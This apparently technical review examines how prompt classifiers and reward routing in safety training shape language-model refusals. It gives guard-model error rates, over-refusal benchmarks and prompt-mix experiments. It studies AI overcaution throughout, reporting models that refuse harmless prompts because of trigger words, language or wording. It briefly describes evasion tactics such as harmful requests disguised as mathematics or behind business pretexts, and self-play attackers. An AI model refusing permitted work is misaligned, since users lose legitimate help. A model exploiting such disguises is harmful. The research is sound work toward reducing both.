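The most important assumption is that the model can't tell the prompts apart. If the wrong labels fall on a type of prompt that the model can recognize, it can learn a separate behavior for that type, and only the share of wrong labels within the type matters. A classifier that mislabels 5% of benign prompts at random is unlikely to mislabel more than a third of any large group. But if all its errors fall on questions about household chemicals, it could mislabel well over a third of those questions and still average 5% across all benign prompts.

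Such a habit can be narrow. *It's Just a Small Weapon* (2026) trained models with a reward that penalized refusing harmful requests rewritten as mathematics. After 60 steps, the models still gave few harmful answers to plainly worded requests. A developer who tested only plainly worded requests could therefore miss the effect of misrouting disguised ones.

### Which rewards tolerate a wrong label?

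The reward designs from earlier sections differ a lot in how they handle the two errors. Kim and colleagues give any clearly safe answer a safety score of 1, so c is 1 for most harmless prompts and a wrong label does little harm. AlphaAlign treats refusing as the ideal answer to a harmful prompt, which puts c near 0 and makes it the least tolerant of wrong labels.

Classifier errors in either direction can make the SARA reward of Zhou and colleagues favor the wrong response. On the harmful route, half of the reward depends on the model recognizing danger in its reasoning. A harmless question sent there contains no danger to recognize, so a good answer can score at most 0.5, while a refusal with early warnings can score close to 1. On the benign route, the reward depends only on whether the answer refuses. If a harmful prompt is sent there, full compliance can score up to 1 and a refusal as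 low as 0.

Beacon, the method from *Rethinking GRPO for Large Reasoning Model Safety Alignment*, does better because its reward for prompts marked benign also depends on safety. Suppose bomb-making instructions score 0.1 for safety, 0.9 for utility and 0.8 for honesty, and a refusal scores 0.9, 0.1 and 0.8. If the classifier marks the request as benign, the reward is the lower of the safety score and the average of all three. The instructions get 0.1 and the refusal gets 0.6, so the refusal still earns the higher reward. If the classifier marks a harmless prompt as harmful, the reward is the safety score alone, which usually leaves a refusal and a useful answer tied. However, Beacon also trains the model to imitate a safe example answer to each prompt marked harmful, so if that example is a refusal, the wrong label causes the model to be trained directly to refuse a harmless prompt.

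OpenAI's rules have a similar safeguard. In *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, all three response types share the same five ranks, and the lowest is for forbidden content. If the classifier marks a bomb request "comply", OpenAI's hand-set weights give a refusal −⅓ and instructions −1. This works only if the grader recognizes the forbidden content without relying on the label.

### How often are prompt classifiers wrong?

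OpenAI's automatic labels agreed with human labels between 85% and 96% of the time, with 85% agreement for "comply" labels and 90% for hard refusals. If those rates hold for the 5,871 training prompts, humans would have marked about 430 of the "comply" prompts for refusal and about 250 of the refusal prompts as "comply". OpenAI trained its rule-based model on the automatic labels, and the model wrongly refused only 3% of acceptable prompts in the human evaluation. A pipeline can evidently work despite disagreement over roughly 12% of its labels, at least when its rewards have a safeguard like the one above.

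Classifiers make more mistakes on adversarial prompts. *Evaluating the Robustness of Large Language Model Safety Guardrails Against Adversarial Attacks* (Young, 2025) tested ten guard models, classifiers that companies use to screen prompts or answers, on 1,445 English prompts. Alibaba's Qwen3Guard-8B did best overall, correctly classifying 91.2% of benign prompts and 82.0% of harmful ones. Meta's Llama Guard 3 8B correctly classified 97.3% of benign prompts but only 21.8% of harmful ones. As a router, it would have sent the other 78% of harmful prompts to the helpfulness reward, more than the two-thirds threshold in the example.

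Qwen3Guard-8B correctly classified 91.0% of prompts from public datasets but only 33.8% of 145 new ones, most of which hid a request behind a business or research pretext. Young suspects that the guard models had overfitted to public tests or even trained on them. The two sets also differ in difficulty and in their share of benign prompts, so the drop in accuracy doesn't prove either explanation. Some of the new labels are also debatable. In one example, someone claiming to work for a vendor asks about the process for accessing a company's vendor database, and many content policies would allow an answer.

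The same test had a category for cases at the edge of a policy. The models combined got 88.9% of these wrong, mostly by letting harmful prompts through, but the category has only ten prompts, so the exact figure means little. The error rate for benign prompts in general was 17.4%.

Two of the ten models also answered the request instead of classifying it, in 13.6% and 11.1% of their responses, and a router has to plan for this failure. For some models, accuracy also depended on how the instructions were worded. Google's ShieldGemma-2B ranged from 48.6% to 69.3% accuracy across seven templates, while Qwen3Guard-8B stayed within one point.

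Language can matter even more than disguise. *HaloGuard 1.0* (2026) describes a prompt classifier that its developers trained on 46 languages. They report these error rates for the smaller version, with 0.8 billion parameters:

| Language group | Safe prompts flagged | Harmful prompts missed |
|---|---|---|
| English | 4.3% | 9.5% |
| European languages, Turkish and Hebrew | 16.2% | 1.0% |
| Chinese, Japanese and Korean | 22.5% | 1.4% |
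| Arabic, Persian and Urdu | 22.9% | 2.0% |
| Hindi, Bengali, Tamil and other Indic languages | 68.5% | 5.8% |
| Southeast Asian languages | 62.7% | 8.7% |

A larger version with 4 billion parameters still flagged 60.7% of safe prompts in Indic languages and 52.6% in Southeast Asian ones. If a developer used the smaller version as a router, q for harmless Hindi prompts could be near 0.685. With d = 0.5, refusing would get a higher average reward than complying whenever the safety reward gave complying less than 0.77. A model can easily recognize Hindi, so it could learn to refuse harmless questions in Hindi while behaving normally in English.

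The benchmarks also contain errors. The *HaloGuard* developers reviewed 1,420 of the classifier's apparent mistakes and concluded that the test's label was wrong in 51.5% of them. Most of these wrong labels marked harmless prompts as harmful. The developers considered 77% of the supposedly missed harmful prompts to be harmless, such as "Create 20 paraphrases of 'I hate you'", but only 3% of the apparent false alarms to be harmful. They applied their own content policy, so another company might agree with the original labels more often. But if training datasets have the same tendency, a pipeline that takes its categories from the dataset will send many harmless prompts to the safety reward.

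Two classifiers with similar accuracy scores can differ in how often they miss harmful prompts and how often they flag harmless ones. *Exstill* (2026), a paper about a chip for running language models, also tests a guard model called Polyglot-DC2-Guard. Its F1 score, which combines missed harm and false alarms, is within one point of Qwen3Guard-Gen-4B's, but it flagged 9.8% of a set of harmless prompts, less than half of Qwen3Guard's rate. A developer who compared them by F1 alone could choose Qwen3Guard and send more than twice as many harmless prompts to the safety route.

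A router with two reward sources must also treat each borderline prompt as either safe or unsafe. The *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* describes a classifier that can label a prompt "controversial". Its strict mode counts these prompts as unsafe, and its loose mode counts them as safe. The report's average scores use whichever mode did better on each test. A router can't choose that way because it has no correct labels to compare against, so it has to use one mode and will make mostly one kind of error on controversial prompts.

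### When an attacker rewrites the prompt

A correct label can become wrong later. In self-play training, one model attacks another, or itself, and the defender learns from the attacks. In *Chasing Moving Targets with Online Self-Play Reinforcement Learning for Safer Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2026) had a single model play both roles. As attacker, it rewrites harmful seed prompts, such as a request for a program that deletes government files, to get past the defender. It also rewrites harmless ones, such as a request for a program that reads public files, to trick the defender into refusing.

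If the rewritten prompt kept the seed's label, the attacker could exploit that label. It could make a harmless request harmful, and the reward would penalize the defender for correctly refusing. It could also remove the harmful content from a harmful request, and the reward would then train the defender to refuse a harmless question.

Liu and colleagues avoid this by having a guard model classify each rewritten prompt before the defender gets its refusal reward, and by giving the attacker extra reward if the new label matches the seed's. In a run that trained the attacker against a fixed defender, the share of rewrites that kept the seed's label fell to about 60%. Reusing the seeds' labels at that point would have mislabeled about 40% of the rewrites, if the guard model's verdicts were correct.

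The fresh label can be wrong too, but the reward limits the damage. The defender gains h for a safe answer and loses h for a harmful one. It also gains k if it refuses a prompt marked harmful or answers one marked benign, and loses k otherwise. Leaving out the small reward for correct formatting, and assuming that the guard model judges the answers correctly, the totals are:

| Prompt | Label | Refuse | Comply | Training favours |
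|---|---|---|---|---|
| Harmful | Harmful | h + k | −h − k | refusing |
| Harmful | Benign | h − k | k − h | refusing, if h is above k |
| Benign | Benign | h − k | h + k | complying |
| Benign | Harmful | h + k | h − k | refusing |

Checking whether the answer is safe protects against a harmful prompt being marked benign, as long as safety counts for more in the reward than the refusal label. It can't correct the opposite error. When a harmless prompt is marked harmful, answering and refusing are both safe, so the wrong label determines which one gets the higher reward.

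Static datasets can have the same problem. The OR-Bench prompts that Kim and colleagues used as harmless training data began as harmful prompts, which a language model rewrote into benign ones that only sound toxic. Other language models then filtered the results. If a rewritten prompt was still harmful and the filter missed it, it would be labeled harmless.

### Has anyone tested wrong labels directly?

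No published study seems to have deliberately flipped the category labels of training prompts and measured the effect on the trained model, so the thresholds above are untested predictions. A fairly simple experiment could test them by flipping 0%, 10%, 20% and 40% of the labels, once at random and once within a single topic, and measuring refusals and violations after each training run.

Several studies have tested errors in preference labels, which record which of two answers is better, rather than errors in prompt categories. *Revisiting Robustness for LLM Safety Alignment via Selective Geometry Control* (2026) flipped up to 40% of preference labels in safety training. Models trained with direct preference optimization got clearly worse as the share of flipped labels rose. The most robust method took part of its training signal from a separate reward model that had not been trained on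 the flipped labels. By analogy, a router's errors should do less harm if the reward sources can assess the prompt independently than if they rely on the router's category label.

*CleanRM* (2026) shows that errors in a reward model's training data carry through reinforcement learning into the final model. The paper trained reward models on PKU-SafeRLHF, a public safety dataset, and used them to train Qwen3-8B with GRPO. Qwen3-8B scored 0.287 on one safety test with an ordinary reward model and almost 80% higher with the paper's noise correction. Much of the problem with this dataset may come from its labels, because annotators marked the safer of two answers as preferred even when both were harmful. As a result, when *Curriculum Learning for Safety Alignment* (2026) used GPT-4o-mini to check the dataset, it judged 82.2% of the preferred answers unsafe.

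Liu and colleagues came closest to testing the classifier itself. They replaced their guard model, WildGuard, with the newer Qwen3Guard and retrained a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model. Eight of 11 safety measures improved, but compliance with XSTest's harmless prompts fell from 96.0% to 94.9%. The guard model judges the answers as well as the prompts, so better prompt labels may explain only part of the change.

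### What can a developer do about it?

Trusting confident labels and sending the rest to a stronger classifier catches only the errors made with low confidence. An early version of *HaloGuard* flagged the Chinese for "the weather is nice today" with almost complete confidence, because its developers had translated only harmful prompts and it had learned to associate other scripts with harm.

Lee and colleagues measured how often Jev, their judge of answers, confidently passed harmful ones. When they accepted verdicts with a confidence of at least 0.93, Jev passed 30 of 267 harmful answers. Raising the threshold to 0.99 cut such misses from 11.2% to 1.9% of the harmful answers, but 63% of all answers then needed a second opinion. The second opinion may not help, because two classifiers can miss the same answers. Llama Guard 3 missed 15 of the same 30, whereas independent errors would have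 produced about three shared misses. Prompt classifiers could well share errors in the same way, though nobody has run this test on a router.

The stronger classifier also has to be accurate on the hard cases. Where Jev was uncertain, GPT-4o mini raised many false alarms, and even the newer gpt-5.6-sol flagged 26% of the harmless answers. Developers can at least set a separate threshold for each category. *HaloGuard* does this, allowing more false alarms where a miss would be dangerous and fewer in categories with many legitimate requests.

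Another option is to score responses to uncertain prompts with both rewards. If the classifier gives a 40% chance of harm, the program could give the safety reward a weight of 0.4 and the helpfulness reward 0.6. On average, this has the same effect as sending 40% of similar prompts to the safety reward, so the earlier formula applies with 0.4 in place of q. With c = 0 and d = 0.5, refusing still gets the higher reward. Weighting makes individual updates less erratic, but it doesn't fix a safety reward that gives credit only for refusing.

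It looks better to give the lowest reward to answers that fail a safety check and rank the rest by helpfulness. Instructions for making a poison gas would then get the lowest reward even if the prompt were mislabeled, and a useful answer about cleaning products would usually score higher than a refusal. The developer could apply this check on every route, which would require running a safety classifier on every answer. The check is still only as accurate as its classifier, and many unsafe answers got past Llama 2's threshold.

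A related method for steering models gives some support for having such a fallback. Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2026), in *HiRoute*, left the model itself unchanged and trained short sequences of numbers, called soft prompts, that the program adds to the user's request. They compared one soft prompt for all risks with a router that mixes four specialized ones, for cybercrime, economic crime, privacy and violence:

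| Model | No soft prompt, safe answers | Specialized, safe answers | Shared, safe answers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mistral 7B | 54.0% | 71.0% | 91.5% |
| Zephyr 7B | 62.7% | 72.5% | 93.0% |

The specialized soft prompts made the safe answers more helpful, with scores of 7.4 and 7.2 compared with 5.3 and 6.1. But when a request didn't fit one of the four categories well, the model had no general safety instruction to use instead. Chen and colleagues think this explains the gap, and their full method uses both specialized and general prompts. HiRoute doesn't route rewards, so this is only an analogy, but a router with several specialized safety rewards could have the same weakness.

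People can also relabel prompts, using the thresholds to decide where to start. A developer only needs the share of errors to be low enough within each recognizable type of prompt. Reviewers could check 50 prompts from each topic and language. If they found five errors in one type, its true error rate would probably be below 22%, which is under even the strictest threshold in the example. They should include prompts that were classified with high confidence, since reviewing only doubtful cases would miss errors there.

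The safety route deserves extra attention when harmful prompts are rare. Suppose 5% of 10,000 English prompts are harmful and the classifier has the smaller *HaloGuard* model's error rates. It would correctly flag about 450 harmful prompts and wrongly flag about 410 harmless ones. Reviewing the flagged prompts, fewer than 900 in total, would find nearly all the false alarms, but finding the 50 or so missed harmful prompts would mean searching the more than 9,000 that weren't flagged.

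Relabelling works less well when the right label is unclear. Annotators of Young's new prompts reached a Cohen's kappa of 0.89, but the two people who labelled answers for Lee and colleagues reached only 0.21. Lee's sample deliberately included many cases on which automatic judges disagreed. If reviewers still disagree after discussing a prompt, the developer can leave it out of training or score it with a reward like Beacon's, where a wrong label does less harm.

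## How does routing affect refusal of borderline requests?

The trained model can refuse harmless questions even if the prompt classifier never makes a mistake. The training program uses the classifier's label to choose a reward source, but the model receives only the prompt. It has to infer from the text which kind of answer will score well, and it may rely on features that happened to separate the categories in training instead of the ones the developer intended.

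For example, a training set might contain 100 correctly labelled prompts with the word "kill". Ninety ask about hurting someone, and ten are about weeds, lights or computer processes. A model that reacts only to the word earns the full reward on 90 prompts if it always refuses and on ten if it always complies, so training makes it refuse all of them. It would earn more by using the rest of the prompt, but only the ten harmless prompts train it to do so. If it already refuses those nearly every time, it rarely produces a good answer for the reward to reinforce.

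The rewards determine the boundary between prompts the model refuses and prompts it answers only where the training set contains harmful and harmless prompts that are similar to each other. Elsewhere, the model generalizes from the most similar training prompts. For example, the training set may contain nothing like a request for help to "slaughter" an opponent at chess.

A developer can give the model information beyond the text of a request. OpenAI trained GPT-6 Astra (September 2026) to refuse a wider range of dual-use requests from users flagged as potentially high risk. But this flag describes the user, so the model still has to judge each request from its wording.

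### One question in two wordings

When a request is close to the line between what a model answers and what it refuses, a small change in wording can determine which it does. As described earlier, o3 fully answered a neutrally worded pyrotechnics request but refused a blunter one for the same details. In the parts of o3's reasoning that Yuan and colleagues published, o3 described the neutral request as technical design work and did the calculations. For the blunter request, o3 described the same task as dangerous instructions for an explosive or incendiary device, concluded that the policy forbade it, and refused in one sentence.

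OpenAI had trained o3 to comply or refuse depending on the prompt's apparent intent. Any reward with only those two outcomes can produce such a jump. Let p be the share of harmful prompts among the training prompts that the model treats as similar to the new one. If complying earns 1 on the benign route and 0 on the harmful route, and refusing earns the reverse, then complying earns 1 − p on average and refusing earns p, so refusing becomes the better choice once p exceeds 0.5. If the neutral wording puts p at 0.45 and the blunter wording puts it at 0.55, the model goes from a full answer to no help.

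This can happen even when the labels are correct. A classifier that sorts by apparent intent could reasonably label the neutral request benign and the blunter one harmful. An attacker then only has to find the neutral wording to get an answer, while a fireworks technician who writes bluntly gets a refusal.

Repeated questioning suggests that current models have fairly sharp boundaries too. In *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, Jordan (2026) asked each of six models the prompts it had refused four more times, excluding those from the harmful test sets. Only 2% to 14% of these prompts, depending on the model, drew a mixture of refusals and other answers. The true share may be higher, because Jordan left out prompts on which the two judges often disagreed, and those probably include many partial answers.

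### Harmless phrases that trigger refusals

Kim and Kim showed in a small experiment how a single word can come to trigger refusal. They fine-tuned an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on 256 harmful prompts, each with an explanation of why the request was harmful. For prompts containing one chosen keyword, about 51 of the 256, they also put a stock refusal sentence before the explanation. They repeated this for five keywords and tested each model on 50 harmless prompts per keyword:

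| Keyword in the harmless prompt | Answered, if the stock refusal went with this keyword | Answered, if it went with another keyword |
|---|---|---|
| Drug | 70% | 80–86% |
| Kill | 76% | 80–86% |
| Money | 36% | 42% |
| Steal | 52% | 64–70% |
| Shoot | 72% | 88–90% |

Some of these gaps amount to two or three prompts, but all five are in the same direction. What the opening sentence says may matter less than using the same one every time. A model trained on explanations that all opened with a stock refusal answered 39% of the safe prompts in XSTest, compared with 71% for a model trained on explanations alone. When every explanation opened with "Thank you for asking!" instead, the model answered 44%. A reward that favours one fixed refusal style, as OpenAI's rules for hard refusals do, could have the same effect, but these experiments trained models on example answers and used no rewards.

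*Deactivating Refusal Triggers* (Xue, Qi and colleagues, 2026) studied whole phrases. The researchers had GPT-4o remove the harmful intent from harmful training prompts and keep everything else. For example, a request to break into a filing cabinet and steal documents became a request to open one legally. They also required GPT-4o to answer each new prompt, to check that the prompt was harmless.

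The researchers then fine-tuned a version of Llama 3 whose refusals had been trained away. The model refused 3.6% of the harmless versions before this fine-tuning and all of them after fine-tuning on refusals alone. When the training also included ordinary harmless instructions, it refused 71% of them, and 45% of looser paraphrases that dropped some of the original details. The drop from 71% to 45% is more informative than the refusal-only result, because a model trained only on refusals may refuse almost anything.

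Xue and colleagues' remedy is to use the harmless versions as benign training data. They compared this with a generic instruction set in a reinforcement learning run with a rule-based reward:

| Test | Before training | Generic benign data | Matched benign data |
|---|---|---|---|
| Harmless OR-Bench-Hard prompts refused | 16.8% | 98.5% | 57.1% |
| Harmless JailbreakBench prompts refused | 10% | 67% | 18% |
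| School maths problems refused | 0% | 0% | 0% |
| Harmful SORRY-Bench prompts answered | 85.7% | 8.2% | 25.3% |
| Harmful HEx-PHI prompts answered | 84.6% | 0.3% | 9.7% |

With generic data, the model learned to treat maths as safe and nearly everything that sounds risky as unsafe. Generic instructions contain few borderline prompts, so they did little to stop the model from refusing more of them. The matched data reduced these refusals but made the model noticeably less safe. Xue and colleagues write that their method brings refusals below their starting level, but on OR-Bench-Hard the rate is still more than three times as high as before training. They also counted refusals by searching for phrases such as "Sorry, I cannot", which can misclassify an answer that apologizes and then helps.

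This evidence supports routing with boundary categories like OpenAI's, in which the benign prompts share their subjects and phrasing with the harmful ones.

Current models respond to more than alarming phrases. Jordan took 265 cases in which a model sometimes refused a request for something usable, such as instructions or a script, and rewrote each request to ask for an explanation of the same topic. The model no longer refused in 263 of the cases.

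### Pairs that differ only in intent

A more direct way to locate the boundary is to test pairs of prompts on the same topic, one on each side of it. *Safety for Whom?* (López-Ávila, García-Ferrero and colleagues, 2026) did this for political persuasion. In its hypothetical scenario, a developer wants a model that refuses to write propaganda or targeted manipulation about an election but still answers factual questions about it.

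This pipeline also routes by label, but it switches the training loss rather than a reward. It trains the model to imitate a refusal when a prompt is labelled harmful. If the prompt is labelled benign, the pipeline penalizes the model for drifting from its original behaviour, much as Beacon does.

Training Qwen3-8B only on refusals of political requests raised its refusal rate on such requests from 9% to 85%. The model also began refusing requests far outside that topic. Its unsafe answers on three general safety tests fell from 26% to 0.1%, but it refused 74% of XSTest's safe prompts, up from 2%, even though those prompts have little to do with political persuasion.

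The researchers then added about 5,000 benign prompts, each written as the harmless counterpart of a harmful one, to a separate training run. They tested the result on 1,539 new pairs:

| Side of the pair | Refused, without benign counterparts | Refused, with benign counterparts |
|---|---|---|
| Benign | 32.9% | 4.2% |
| Harmful | 91.9% | 87.7% |

The model wrongly refused about 443 fewer prompts and wrongly answered about 64 more. Most developers would probably accept that tradeoff for political questions, but not for questions about nerve agents. The same generator produced the training and test pairs, so the gain may be smaller on pairs that people write. The results also come from only one topic and one fine-tuned model.

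### How do researchers measure over-refusal?

Researchers usually measure over-refusal by counting how often a model refuses harmless prompts that resemble harmful ones. *XSTest* (2023) has 250 safe handwritten prompts in ten categories, with unsafe counterparts to catch models that answer everything. It attributes over-refusal to "lexical overfitting", or too much sensitivity to particular words. Its labels are fairly easy to agree on. According to *CourtGuard* (2026), disagreement is likely mainly over questions that are safe but sensitive, such as some about privacy.

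*OR-Bench* (2024) automated the work by rewriting toxic prompts into harmless ones. It started with 2,000 toxic prompts in each of ten categories and produced about 80,000 harmless prompts. An early version of GPT-3.5 refused 49% of these, and Claude 2.1 refused 73%. Newer models refused far fewer, so the benchmark also includes a subset, OR-Bench-Hard, made up of prompts that several leading models still refused. A model's refusal rate on OR-Bench-Hard is therefore a poor estimate of how often it refuses ordinary users.

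Jordan ran these and several newer sets on six models in August 2026. OKTest also uses harmless prompts with alarming words. PHTest separates harmless prompts from controversial ones, and EVOREFUSE and FalseReject contain harmless prompts designed to be harder. The table gives the percentage that each model refused:

| Test | Prompts | Opus 5 | Gemini 3 Flash | GPT-5.6 Sol | Gemini 3.1 Pro | GPT-5 mini | Haiku 4.5 |
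|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| XSTest | 250 | 0.4 | 0.4 | 0.8 | 0.4 | 2.8 | 1.6 |
| OKTest | 300 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 0.3 | 1.7 |
| PHTest, harmless | 2,027 | 1.5 | 1.7 | 1.6 | 2.8 | 2.3 | 5.7 |
| PHTest, controversial | 1,149 | 3.0 | 5.8 | 4.4 | 8.4 | 10.2 | 20.1 |
| EVOREFUSE | 582 | 2.2 | 2.7 | 5.7 | 5.0 | 11.2 | 11.9 |
| OR-Bench-Hard | 1,319 | 6.2 | 7.0 | 9.9 | 19.3 | 25.9 | 32.8 |
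| FalseReject | 1,187 | 15.7 | 15.2 | 26.3 | 27.1 | 36.7 | 45.2 |

XSTest no longer distinguishes between leading models. It can still reveal a training run that has gone badly wrong, as it did for López-Ávila and colleagues, but a developer comparing two decent reward designs needs one of the harder sets.

The scoring method can change the ranking. Jordan counted a refusal only when two judge models from other companies agreed on it. By that measure, GPT-5 mini refused 20.9% of all prompts, including harmful ones, and Opus 5 refused 11.5%. Searching for stock refusal phrases instead gave rates of 32.8% and 7.0%, because GPT-5 mini often opens with such a phrase and then answers, while Opus 5 tends to refuse conversationally.

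A user may also get a refusal that the model didn't write. On OR-Bench-Hard, a separate classifier blocked 17.4% of the prompts to Opus 5, nearly three times as many as the model itself refused. Anthropic reports that Opus 5 has one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model, and Jordan's figures match this only if one excludes these blocks. For Claude Fable 5, *Claude's Benchmark Problems* describes a test by the company Vals AI in which nearly 100% of biology and cybersecurity questions were refused. Changing the reward in training would not change what a separate classifier blocks.

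Low refusal rates aren't enough either, since a model that answers everything gets a perfect score. In *RefusalBench*, Weidener, Brkić and colleagues (2026) wrote 47 sets of three biology prompts. The prompts in each set describe the same protein-design task, but the target changes from a harmless human protein to a dangerous pathogen or toxin. Refusal rates across 19 models ran from under 1% to about 95%. The researchers also subtracted each model's refusal rate on the harmless prompts from its rate on the dual-use ones. Grok 4.20 had the largest difference, 0.79, although it ranked seventh by overall refusal rate. A larger difference is better only if models should refuse the dual-use prompts, which is debatable because those prompts still have a legitimate research purpose.

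### How should a developer reward the middle category?

If a developer has a category for prompts between harmful and benign, it can score responses to them for helpfulness, for safety, or with a third reward that favours limited help. For the pyrotechnics request, limited help could mean pointing to professional standards and the manufacturer's data without supplying the figures. GPT-5 gave roughly that answer to the same wording that o3 had answered in full.

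Even two routes can produce limited help if the safety source gives it enough credit. In the earlier formula, add a limited answer that scores 0.6 on the benign route and b on the harmful route. Its average reward is 0.6(1 − p) + bp, and the best answer depends on p as follows:

| Safety score for limited help (b) | Full answer is best | Limited help is best | Refusal is best |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | p below 0.50 | never | p above 0.50 |
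| 0.8 | p below 0.33 | p from 0.33 to 0.75 | p above 0.75 |
| 1 | p below 0.29 | p above 0.29 | never |

Limited help can earn the most reward only if its two scores add up to more than 1. Rewarding only refusals, as in the first row, therefore forces the jump that o3 made. A safety classifier that passes any harmless text is closer to the case in the last row. GRPO's rescaling would shift the cut-offs. The model also has to produce some limited answers before any reward can reinforce them.

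Scoring for helpfulness teaches the model to answer in full. Kim and colleagues do this with harmless prompts that are easy to mistake for harmful ones. This is the right choice for such prompts, since a question about killing a Python process, for example, should get a complete answer. But when the danger of a request lies in the details, the same reward encourages the model to supply them. The experiments with matched benign data show some of this risk, since false refusals fell but the models also answered harmful prompts more often.

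The effect of **scoring for safety** depends on which answers the source rewards. If it rewards only refusals, the model learns to refuse borderline requests, and the spread of refusals from politics to XSTest suggests that the model will refuse other requests too. If it rewards any safe answer, the model learns to avoid dangerous details but not to be useful, because a vague paragraph scores as high as careful general guidance.

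A third reward can credit the safe part of an answer and penalize both dangerous details and bare refusals. The best evidence comes from a controlled experiment at OpenAI. Yuan and colleagues trained two otherwise matched models, one to either comply or refuse and the other to be as helpful as the policy allows. The second model was safer on dual-use prompts, and its safe answers to them were slightly more helpful. On requests related to illicit behaviour, human reviewers rated 90% of the second model's answers safe, compared with 87% of the first's. They found the second model's answer more helpful in 53% of comparisons and the first's in 30%.

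That experiment is better evidence for giving limited help than for training it through a separate route. OpenAI used the new reward on all safety-related prompts, and by its automatic grading, helpfulness rose most on malicious ones, where the model began offering useful alternatives when it refused. For agents, Sha and colleagues built a separate route that rewards asking for confirmation, but they didn't compare it with sending the same prompts to either of the other two rewards. No published experiment seems to compare all three rewards on the same borderline prompts.

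Limited help can also spread to questions that deserve a full answer. In Weidener and colleagues' test, models gave partial answers with caveats to 18.0% of the prompts about harmless proteins and 13.5% of the dual-use ones, partly because they refused more of the dual-use prompts outright. An ordinary over-refusal test would count most of the partial answers to harmless prompts as successes. A developer who adds a reward for limited help should therefore also measure how complete the answers to harmless prompts are, and should keep prompts that merely sound dangerous out of the category that earns this reward.

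## What mix of harmful, borderline and benign prompts works?

When each category has its own reward source, the number of prompts in a category affects how strongly that source shapes the model. A developer who adds harmful prompts gives the safety reward more influence without changing any reward. Published recipes range from one harmful prompt for every two benign ones to five harmful prompts for every benign one. There is more evidence about which benign prompts to include than about the best ratio.

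### The mix as a hidden weight

Suppose a training set has 2,000 prompts, all either harmful or benign. Averaged over the whole set, the update to the model is

update = h × (average update from a harmful prompt) + (1 − h) × (average update from a benign prompt)

where h is the harmful share. At 70% harmful, 1,400 prompts go to the safety reward and 600 to the helpfulness reward, so the weights are 0.7 and 0.3. At 30% harmful, the weights are the other way round. Going from 30% to 70% makes the safety reward about 5.4 times as influential relative to the helpfulness reward.

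With GRPO, the prompt mix is one of the few ways to set this balance, because standardization cancels a change in a reward's scale but not a change in the number of prompts. Weights on each category's loss, like Meta's task weights, have a similar effect, but they don't make the prompts more varied. If the total number of prompts is fixed, adding harmful prompts also displaces benign ones, so the model sees fewer kinds of requests it should answer.

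The stated ratio can be far from the effective one, because a group of answers with identical scores contributes nothing under GRPO. In Lee and colleagues' Llama runs, this happened to at least 70% of the groups on harmful prompts. The table assumes 75%, and assumes that every benign group contributes:

| Stated harmful share | Harmful prompts | Harmful prompts that contribute | Benign prompts | Effective harmful share |
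|---|---|---|---|---|
| 70% | 1,400 | 350 | 600 | 37% |
| 30% | 600 | 150 | 1,400 | 10% |

A model trained on a mix that looks heavy on safety can still get most of its updates from benign prompts. The effective share of harmful prompts depends partly on how hard they are for that model.

### What happens as the harmful share rises?

Kim and colleagues tested the mix of prompts most directly. They trained their 1.5-billion-parameter model on mixes of 2,000 prompts, of which 10%, 30%, 50%, 70% or 90% were harmful. Half of the harmless prompts were ordinary instructions and half were borderline ones from the easier part of OR-Bench. The 70% mix, for example, had 1,400 harmful prompts, 300 ordinary ones and 300 borderline ones.

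As the share of harmful prompts rose, the models resisted more attacks but also refused more of XSTest's harmless prompts and wrote shorter reasoning. The shorter reasoning is a concern because the model seems to reason longer when the right answer is less obvious. The model trained on the even mix averaged 290 tokens (word fragments) of reasoning on requests for hate speech and 457 on requests for advice it may be unqualified to give.

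Unlike in reinforcement learning, changing the share of harmful prompts had little effect on safety when models were fine-tuned on example answers or trained with direct preference optimization. Findings about ratios in fine-tuning may therefore not apply to reinforcement learning.

Single points on such a curve can be noisy. *Addressing Over-Refusal in LLMs with Competing Rewards*, a later paper by two of the same researchers, reports that quality can vary within and between training runs, and so averages the parameters of four runs for each method. The trend across all five mixes is more convincing than the gap between any two neighbouring mixes.

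OpenAI had found the same trade-off in 2024. For *Rule Based Rewards for Language Model Safety*, it split about 6,700 safety prompts into training and test sets. By human labels, the training set had 2,679 prompts to answer, 2,679 that required a hard refusal and 513 that required a soft one. The automatic labels used to choose the rules put 2,855 prompts in the first group and 2,537 in the second, so labelling errors shifted the mix slightly. OpenAI didn't correct the mix because it wanted to use the same prompts for every method.

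The researchers then varied the mix while training a medium-sized model. Raising the ratio of hard-refusal prompts to prompts the model should answer made the model safer, but it also refused more acceptable requests. In another test, they varied the number of safety prompts mixed in with ordinary training prompts. Adding more safety prompts improved safety, slightly increased over-refusal and improved refusal style the most.

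In a separate experiment, OpenAI set the weights on the rules by hand. When it made them ten times as large, the share of answers without forbidden content rose from 96.2% to 98.6%, and the share of hard refusals in the ideal style rose from 2.9% to 67.5%. The share of acceptable prompts that the model didn't refuse fell from 90.3% to 87.7%. Adding safety prompts moved each measure in the same direction as increasing the weights did, as one would expect if the mix acts as a weight.

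A rare response type can also get too little training. The model's soft refusals had poor style at first, when there were about a quarter as many soft-refusal prompts as prompts the model should answer (OpenAI's figure; the human labels give closer to a fifth). Adding soft-refusal prompts until the two numbers were about equal improved the style without hurting the other safety measures. A developer who adds a route for limited help should probably check for the same problem, since even a well-designed reward has little effect if few prompts use it.

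### Which benign prompts help most?

Kim and colleagues also compared mixes with and without the borderline prompts, which they scored for helpfulness like any other harmless prompt. Including them reduced refusals while maintaining safety, whether harmful prompts made up 50%, 70% or 90% of the set. At 90%, only about 100 prompts, or 5% of the total, were borderline, so a small number can apparently help.

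The share of harmful prompts among borderline cases can differ from the share in the overall mix. Suppose that 200 of the 1,400 harmful prompts in the 70% mix closely resemble questions that a harmless user might ask. If the 600 benign prompts are all about recipes and essays, every borderline prompt in training is harmful, and refusing all of them earns the highest reward. If 300 of the benign prompts are borderline instead, only 40% of the borderline prompts are harmful, even though the overall mix is still 70% harmful.

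This would also explain why Xue and colleagues got fewer false refusals with 248 matched benign prompts than with about 22,000 generic ones. López-Ávila and colleagues saw a gain from benign counterparts in two versions of their training data. Verifying the pairs brought no significant further improvement, so a developer may not need perfect pairs.

López-Ávila and colleagues also generated harmless prompts from a grid that pairs alarming words with innocent contexts, such as "shoot" in competitive gaming or "morphine" in academic chemistry. A developer could use such a grid to find gaps in a training set, for example if every prompt that mentions morphine comes from someone trying to buy it illegally.

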